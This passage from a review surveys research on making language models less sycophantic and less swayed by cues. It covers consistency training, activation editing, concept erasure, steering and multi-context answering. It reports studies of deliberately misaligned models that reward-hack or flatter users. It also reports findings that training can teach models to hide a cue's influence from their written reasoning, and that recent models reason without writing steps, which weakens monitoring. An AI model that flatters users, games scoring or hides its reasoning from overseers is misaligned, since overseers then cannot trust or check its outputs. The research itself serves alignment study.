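In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions with four methods: BCT, ACT, attention matching, and rate matching (a reinforcement-learning method). Every training prompt began with a suggested answer. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, though BCT had little effect on Llama.

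The researchers then took questions that the models got wrong without a hint, and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint on more than half of the questions. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop for right hints differed from the drop for wrong ones by between −2 and +7 points. The original studies of these methods used only wrong hints, so they couldn't detect that training also made models follow right hints less.

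Whether this is a fault depends on how often the hints are right. The suggested answer was correct on only 239 of the training questions, or 20%, which is slightly worse than guessing, since most of the questions have four options. Learning to ignore such hints was reasonable, but a model trained this way may also ignore a user who is right 90% of the time. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT with targets that depended on whether the hint was correct. This mostly weakened the whole effect and did not make the models selective about which hints to follow.

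The training worked well when a hint came before the answer options and much less well when it came after them. At the very end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the hint's effect, and BCT made Llama more suggestible than before. Stronger hints at the end do not explain the gap, because among hints that had originally been about equally effective in both places, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the effect before the options and 17% after them. The models seem to have learned something narrower than a general rule such as "ignore the user's guess", which would work anywhere in the prompt. The suffix restriction may explain part of the gap for ACT, but not for BCT, which has no such restriction. Chua and colleagues had varied the hint's position in their training data, which looks like a sensible precaution.

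Gupta and colleagues also examined a small set of attention heads through which hints affect the answer. Some of these heads read the suggested letter, and others write its effect into the residual stream. On prompts where a hint still misled the trained models, the researchers reset these heads to the values they have without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers, so hints still affected answers through these heads after training. Most of the errors left after training came from kinds of cue that the training had not included, so the result is weaker evidence about the trained hint.

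Training seems to have reduced how much of the hint's effect enters this route. The researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. Either of the two blocks before these heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement from ACT and attention matching, while the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. This looks more like the trained models blocking the hint's effect early than cancelling it later, and blocking it early is the better outcome. But a hint with different wording or placement can still affect the answer.

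### When the clean reply is at fault

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, raise the main objection to the whole approach: a model can be consistently wrong. They tested seven methods on 108 deliberately misaligned models, which they made by fine-tuning open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on bad examples. Each had one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking*: exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored.
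- *Emergent misalignment*: broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training, for example on risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation*: judging restaurant reviews by features such as the word "ambiance", which went with particular ratings in training.
- *Sycophancy*: confirming users' wrong arithmetic, after training on examples in which the users were always right.

Africa and Mani then applied consistency training and measured how much the rate of misbehaviour changed, in percentage points. Each cell covers 20 runs and also gives the share of runs in which the fault became less common:

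| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

ACT cut reward hacking by 55 points but raised sycophancy, which it is supposed to reduce, by 19. BCT's increase in sycophancy was less consistent and could be due to chance, as could both results for spurious correlation.

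The other five methods produce new replies and fine-tune the model on them. Some choose among several candidates, for instance by picking the one the model assigns the highest probability. Another has the model revise its own draft. These methods had smaller effects, but they also tended to reduce reward hacking and increase sycophancy.

To explain when choosing among candidates does harm, Africa and Mani define the probability that a reply with score $s$ is misaligned,

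$$\eta(s) = P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

They prove that if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, picking the best-scoring of $k$ replies never lowers the misalignment rate, and neither does increasing $k$. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, picking the best-scoring reply and increasing $k$ never raise the rate. Suppose 60% of a model's replies are sycophantic and $k = 3$. If sycophantic replies always score higher, the method picks one unless all three replies are honest, so 94% of the chosen replies are sycophantic. If they always score lower, the share is 22%. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the share stays at 60%.

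Their data mostly look like the last case. The probability of misalignment usually differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring replies, so selection should have made little difference. With $k = 1$, where there is nothing to select, reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B still fell by 22 points with one method and 17 with another, at least as much as with larger $k$. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is *distributional shift*, meaning that the new training replies as a whole differ from what the faulty model would normally write.

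That can't be the full explanation either. One of the two methods samples a single reply when $k = 1$, so its training replies should follow the model's own distribution, apart from sampling settings. The 17-point drop may come from further training on fresh prompts, which could weaken a habit that a short fine-tuning run had taught the model. The researchers acknowledge that they still lack a complete causal explanation.

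A control partly separates the two causes. *Greedy self-training* fine-tunes a model on its single most probable reply to each prompt, with no scoring, choosing or revising. It reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, so plain self-training explains some of the benefit. But it barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), whereas choosing the most probable candidate raised it by 4.2 points and revising drafts raised it by 7.8. Choosing and revising therefore seem to encourage sycophancy.

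None of this explains the 19 points for ACT, which neither chooses nor revises. Africa and Mani point to the training target as the explanation. The ordinary models that Irpan and colleagues trained usually answered clean prompts honestly, so consistency training spread that honesty to the wrapped prompts. The deliberately sycophantic models often misbehaved on clean prompts too, so it spread the misbehavior. The details are less clear, because their example of a clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with. These models may have learned to open with validation and praise regardless of the prompt.

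If a model answers 60% of clean questions correctly and copies its clean replies perfectly on wrapped prompts, it will also get 60% of the wrapped prompts right, even when the user's hint is right 90% of the time. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful requests, they kept only the prompts to which the model's clean reply was already safe.

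The risk also seems smaller for finished chat assistants. In a comparison on Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base models, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterwards.

### Resisting one pressure, yielding to another

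Training against one kind of pressure can change how a model responds to a different kind. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B. In one task, a user rejects every reply for 20 turns, and another model scores the replies from 0 to 10 for signs of distress. BCT with calm replies as targets cut the average score from 4.50 to 0.54.

The calmer model was less safe, complying with 87% of harmful requests in a separate test, up from 49%. The researchers suspect that it had learned to stay calm and keep cooperating even when it should refuse. It also became easier to mislead, as the effect of an argument for a wrong answer grew by 14.4 points. A model can evidently learn to keep an even tone with a hostile user while becoming worse at judging what the user tells it.

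Training against sycophancy by matching MLP states reduced the effect of hints to 4% of its original size but raised the distress score to 5.91. The three internal methods also increased distress when the researchers used them to train directly on the rejection task. In that task, the wrapped prompt contains a long conversation that mostly has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the loss doesn't specify what the activations should be.

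Some transfer was helpful. BCT on harmful requests reduced the effect of hints to 42% of its original size. Oddly, it barely changed compliance in the harmful-request test, which was 51% afterward, so it is unclear what the model learned that helped it against hints.

### Matching how often a model follows a hint

BCT trains a model to reproduce its entire reply to a clean prompt, and that reply never mentions a hint. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn that the model may learn not to mention a hint that still influences its answer. This would make written reasoning less useful for catching shortcuts.

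Their alternative, *rate matching*, considers only the final answer. For each question, it samples 128 replies to the clean prompt and 128 to the wrapped one, and compares how often they choose the suggested option. Call these rates $p$ and $p'$. Each reply to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

$$r = -(p' - p)\,(T - p')$$

where $T$ is 1 if the reply chose the suggested option and 0 if it did not. Suppose the model chooses that option 5% of the time on the clean prompt and 40% on the wrapped one. A reply that follows the hint earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that resists earns +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the resisting replies more likely. Once the rates match, every reward is zero. The model may discuss the hint as much as it likes.

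Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to resist arguments for wrong options, then tested them with six kinds of cue on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. BCT worked better than rate matching on the trained cue. On the other five, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only rate matching gave a significant average reduction for GPT-OSS. Rate matching needed 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it also needed more than 16,000 sampled replies to those 64 questions.

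The clearest difference between BCT and rate matching was in how often the models mentioned a cue when it had apparently changed their answer. BCT substantially reduced this proportion. Rate matching did not significantly reduce it for any untrained cue, though it did for GPT-OSS on the trained cue.

Chance may account for part of the drop in openness after BCT. The researchers sampled one reply to each version of a question, and a model that guesses among five options will switch from another option to the suggested one 16% of the time, even if the cue has no influence. As real influence declines, these chance switches make up a larger share of all switches, and the model has no reason to mention the cue in them. But on Llama, rate matching reduced the influence of untrained cues as much as BCT did without the same loss of openness, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

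Rate matching can leave a model favouring one answer letter. After Gupta and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, the model answered (D) to 54% of clean questions. A model that favours (D) this heavily will rarely follow a hint towards another letter, and much of its apparent resistance came from this habit. The reward compares the two rates but doesn't keep the clean rate where it was. Imran and colleagues describe an optional extra reward that would hold it steady, but did not use it in their experiments. On Llama, rate matching still clearly outperformed the other methods after a correction for such habits, and its results depended least on where the hint appeared.

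### Consistency as a general objective

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make consistency an explicit training objective. Ordinary training evaluates one reply at a time, but a sycophantic reply can look reasonable until you compare it with the reply to another user. They also argue that more data is unlikely to fix this, because sycophancy persists even though developers have used nearly all the easily obtained text.

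Their proposal scores replies in groups. For two related prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ with replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, a function $\phi$ is 0 if the replies are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well the model does on ordinary data with known answers or rewards. For sycophancy, the two prompts ask the same question but reveal different preferences, and $\phi$ requires replies with the same meaning. Pres and colleagues include $\mathcal{L}$ to rule out trivial solutions, such as a model that always picks (A). They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy.

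Taken literally, the second term also penalizes uncertainty that the hint did not cause. Suppose a model answers (A) 70% of the time and (B) 30%, with or without a hint, so the hint has no effect. Two separately sampled replies still disagree 42% of the time, and $\phi$ averages −0.42. The model can bring $\phi$ to zero by becoming certain of either answer. Rate matching compares answer frequencies instead of single replies, so it would not penalize this model.

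The framework's main advantage for framing is that it covers changes that should affect the reply as well as those that should not. Pres and colleagues use *equivariance* for the requirement that a change to the prompt produce a corresponding change in the reply. If a model learns a new fact, for example, its answers to questions that depend on that fact should change too. A developer could use the same template to require that a model move further towards a user who has been right 90% of the time than towards one who has been right 60% of the time. BCT, ACT and rate matching, as tested so far, include no such requirement.

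## Can the dependence be edited out or corrected at answer time?

Consistency training changes how a model responds to a whole class of prompts. A narrower approach is to edit the weights or activations that carry the dependence on framing. Editing works best when one part of the network causes the errors in the same way every time, which is often not the case. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its answer by asking the question in several ways.

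### Taking away familiar words

Familiar words can act as a cue, much as tone can. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tests this on questions about cause and effect by replacing the names of the variables with placeholders such as X1, while keeping the numbers and the correct answer the same. One question, from CLadder, says that an alarm rings with a probability of 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and asks whether drinking coffee increases the chance of the alarm ringing. Qwen2.5-14B was certain of the right answer, "yes", with the original words, but leaned towards "no" with 55% confidence when they were replaced.

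Nine open models with at least 70 billion parameters averaged 64.2% on CLadder's questions about interventions, and 57.5% with placeholders. Their average fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS, which asks what would have happened if things had been different, and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE, which asks about everyday causes.

The largest losses are the hardest to interpret. CRASS and e-CARE don't list their variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. Suppose a glass fell on a stone floor and the question is whether it broke or bounced. Nobody can answer that once the glass and the floor have become X1 and X2, so replacing every noun is not an admissible transformation of such a question. CLadder is a fairer test, but even its replacements can be clumsy. The coffee question still describes people who "drink coffee", but then reads "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?"

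CLadder also has questions whose variables are made-up words. Replacing the made-up words left average accuracy almost unchanged in five smaller models, as we would expect if familiar words were the cue. But the models already scored close to chance on these questions, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

Asking the five smaller models to write out the causal structure before answering cut the gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points, mostly by lowering accuracy on the original questions. Better prompts therefore helped less than the smaller gap suggests.

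### Training on both versions

Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, tried to remove the dependence with a small change to the weights. The method trains a low-rank adapter on each CLadder question $q$ together with its placeholder version $T(q)$, by minimizing

$$L(q) + L(T(q)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)$$

$L$ is the usual loss on the correct answer. $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities for the permitted answers to the two versions, and the KL terms penalize any difference between $p$ and $p'$.

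Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 200 CLadder questions rose from 62.5% to 86.8% with the original words and from 54.5% to 89.3% with placeholders. This seems to close a gap of 8 points. On a larger set of 1,000 questions, however, the gap had been only about 2 points before training, so the adapter mostly learned to answer CLadder questions. A more informative test is whether the gap also narrows on CRASS and e-CARE, which were not in the training data. These are the gaps before and after training, in percentage points:

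| Model | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0 → 23.7 | 20.7 → 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.4 → 16.8 | 23.2 → 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.5 → 22.5 | 19.5 → 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5 → 31.3 | 24.0 → 17.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 30.0 → 29.0 | 20.5 → 18.5 |

The training carried over to CRASS in the Qwen and Llama models. On e-CARE, it helped Llama but did little for the Qwen models, and the gap grew in the largest Qwen model. Since the placeholder versions of these questions lack all the nouns, a perfect reasoner would probably have a gap too.

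The method harmed some models. Phi-3-mini's CLadder gap closed mainly because the model got worse at the original questions. With the standard settings, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. A lower learning rate and fewer steps reduced that loss to 7 points but left the CRASS gap almost unchanged. The invariance can also depend on the choice of placeholder. When Yu replaced X1 and X2 with VAR_A and VAR_B, the gap in Qwen2.5-14B grew from 8.5 points before training to 14.5 after.

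The penalty for disagreement contributed little. Training on both versions without it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's CRASS gap from 34.3 to 18.2 points, while the full objective, which includes the penalty, reduced it to 23.4. As in most of the earlier comparisons, most of the improvement came from the varied data.

Yu argues that the placeholder version still gives the model the information it needs, but that the model reads it out wrongly. Yu supports this partly with activation patching. Copying the last token's state from the original run into the placeholder run, four-fifths of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, made the two answers agree on 97% of questions. But that state seems to contain a finished answer, because when Yu copied it from a randomly chosen other question, the model gave that question's answer 93% of the time. The patch therefore shows where the answer is, but not whether the placeholder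 run had the information needed to work it out.

If the model misread every placeholder question in the same way, a single correction should work for all of them. Yu fitted maps from placeholder states to original ones and applied them without any training. A typical linear map lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on placeholder questions from 54% to 48%. The best of many maps, including non-linear ones, cut the CRASS gap only from 33.5 to 31.0 points. On a set of logic puzzles, though, a non-linear map reduced a 9-point gap to 1 point. For causal questions, the necessary correction seems to differ from one question to the next.

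### Localized, distributed and entangled failures

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) examined whether the location of an error predicts how easily it can be repaired. They altered 677 GSM8K problems by swapping people's names or changing how numbers were written, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". On 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems, depending on the model, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters solved the original but failed the altered version. For 60 of these failures from each model, the researchers patched the states at the altered tokens with those from the original run, one layer at a time. In a second test, they deleted the output of each layer's attention step or MLP block to see whether the right answer returned.

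They call a model's failures *localized* if patching repairs more than half of them. If patching repairs less than a tenth, they call the failures *distributed* when deleting attention outputs restores more answers than deleting MLP outputs, and *entangled* when deleting MLP outputs restores more.

Han and colleagues then tried to repair all the failures. They either fine-tuned a few chosen layers or added a fixed vector, the average difference between the activations on original and altered problems. The last column gives the share of failures that the better method corrected:

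| Type | Model | Corrected by patching | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Entangled | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |
| Distributed | Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |

ROME, which edits the weights of an MLP block directly, made Qwen's results slightly worse (−1.1%), and most of the edited model's replies were malformed.

The classification is tentative because only one model represents each type, so something else about Llama could explain its higher repair rate. The difference between distributed and entangled failures is also small. In Mistral, deleting attention outputs restored 27 of 60 answers and deleting MLP outputs restored 21, compared with 24 and 29 in Qwen. Some of the repairs may also be luck, since the answers were chosen because they were wrong, and almost any change to a model will correct a few of them.

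More important, patching corrected 72% of the sampled failures in Llama, while the best repair corrected only 12% of all failures. Patching used activations from the original version of each problem. A deployed model doesn't have that version, and if it did, it could simply answer it. An edit has to apply the same correction to every problem, so knowing where an error arises isn't enough to fix it. Activation consistency training has the right activations for each prompt, but only during training.

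### Removing a direction

*Concept erasure* is less demanding because it only removes a signal and doesn't have to supply the right one. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 along which activations differ between calm and angry prompts. Erasure replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v$$

The formula for removing several directions at once is $h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$, where the columns of $Q$ are orthonormal.

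Suppose an activation has two coordinates and anger subtracts 10 from the first, so that $v = (1, 0)$. Later layers calculate a score of 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second, and answer (A), the right answer, if it is positive. Erasure sets the first coordinate to zero. The table shows three ways in which the network might store the answer:

| Calm activation | Angry activation | Calm score | Angry score | Score after erasure |
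|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | (−10, 5) | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| (3, 4) | (−7, 4) | 5 | −1 | 3.2 |
| (8, 0.25) | (−2, 0.25) | 5 | −1 | 0.2 |

In every row, anger changes the answer to (B) and erasure restores (A). In the first row, the answer is stored entirely in the second coordinate, so erasure removes none of it. In the last row, tone and content overlap almost completely. Erasure gives the calm and angry prompts the same answer but leaves a score so close to zero that a small disturbance could change it.

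Emotion directions in real models respond to a prompt's content as well as its tone. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, increased activity along the "terrified" direction in late layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful. Erasing this direction to make a model less sensitive to fear might also make it less likely to notice the overdose.

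Later layers can write an erased direction back into the residual stream, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects its direction out at all 80 layers of a model and compares the result with erasing a random direction. Developers can make the erasure permanent by multiplying every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $I - vv^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Developers can also erase a direction during fine-tuning and stop erasing it afterward, a method Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025 as *concept ablation fine-tuning*. During training, a later layer receives activations with no component along $v$, so it gets no signal about how to respond to that direction. After training, the model can again use the direction as it did before. This could prevent a new dependence, for example when the angry users in the training data happen to be right more often. It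 would not remove an existing dependence, and the model might still learn the cue from another direction that carries it.

### Side effects

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested how removing emotion signals affects accuracy on a task where tone is part of the content. They found directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models and partly erased them while the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.39 points more in the smaller model, and 1.10 points more in the larger one, than when the researchers made equally large changes in random directions. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, small enough to be due to chance. Full erasure could reduce accuracy further, because matching the size of the random changes limited how much of the emotion signal the researchers removed.

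*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it. It can greatly reduce sycophancy. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), it did so in all 30 combinations of model and prompt. In one, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 76.5% to 24.3%. The paper suggests that steering largely suppresses deference to authority, which would also reduce the influence of an authority who is right.

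Steering can also change a model's manner. Sofroniew and colleagues found that suppressing positive emotion directions such as "loving" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic but harsher. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. Steering can reduce general ability too, and *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses only steering strengths that lower MMLU accuracy by no more than 5%.

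A better sycophancy score doesn't always mean that steering worked as intended. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports a vector that pushed SmolLM3-3B towards the same letter on every two-option question, whichever option was right. The score fell whether the researchers added the vector or subtracted it. A direction that a probe can read easily may have little effect on behaviour. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that erasing three empathy-related directions at every layer of three models clearly changed the empathy score in only one of the nine combinations of direction and model.

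### Answering in several contexts

Lopez-Paz proposes leaving the weights and activations alone and looking for an invariant answer when somebody asks a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer, and turn these into contexts.
2. Have the model answer the question in each context, with written reasoning if possible.
3. Show the model all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
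4. Return the common part, or abstain if there is none.

Developers could also fine-tune the model on the common answer, with the same risk of entrenching errors as in consistency training.

In his example, the model considers a patient's symptoms as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The common part need not be the most likely answer in any single context. Each specialist might put a different disease first, while all three mention the same drug as a possible cause.

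The usual alternative, *self-consistency*, samples several answers to the same prompt and takes a majority vote. Voting reduces random error but can amplify the effect of framing. If an expert's remark makes a model choose the wrong option 70% of the time, a vote among 11 samples will choose it about 92% of the time, and a vote among more samples will choose it even more often. Varying the context could reveal that the answer depends on the remark.

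This works only if the remark varies across contexts. In Lopez-Paz's sketch, the model receives the full question in every context. If the user's message includes the expert's advice, every version includes it too, and they may all share the wrong answer. Someone would first have to separate the question from its framing, as the neutralizer in *TEMPER* does for emotional tone.

Requiring strict agreement would also often make a model abstain on questions that a majority vote would get right. If a model is right 95% of the time in each of ten contexts, and its errors are independent, all ten answers will be right only 60% of the time. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that too many contexts can leave a common answer with no content. For questions about values, he points to a method that preserves the range of views instead of looking for what they share.

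Lopez-Paz proposes the procedure but reports no experiments. A fair test would give voting the same number of samples. It would also include remarks that are good evidence, because discarding everything that varies between contexts could discard them too.

### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Lopez-Paz's procedure relies on written reasoning to show where two answers diverge, but recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

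The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports AISI's figures for mathematics in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening faster than the team expected.

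School arithmetic like that in *TEMPER* is far easier than a 40-minute competition problem. A model that can do it without writing anything down may reach an answer first and then write steps that fit that answer. If so, the written steps in a calm context and an angry one could diverge at a point that did not contribute to the error.

Comparing final answers doesn't require any written reasoning, so this part of the procedure still works, as long as repeated answers to the same prompt serve as a baseline. But the comparison can't show how the context influenced the answer, or which of the answers is right.
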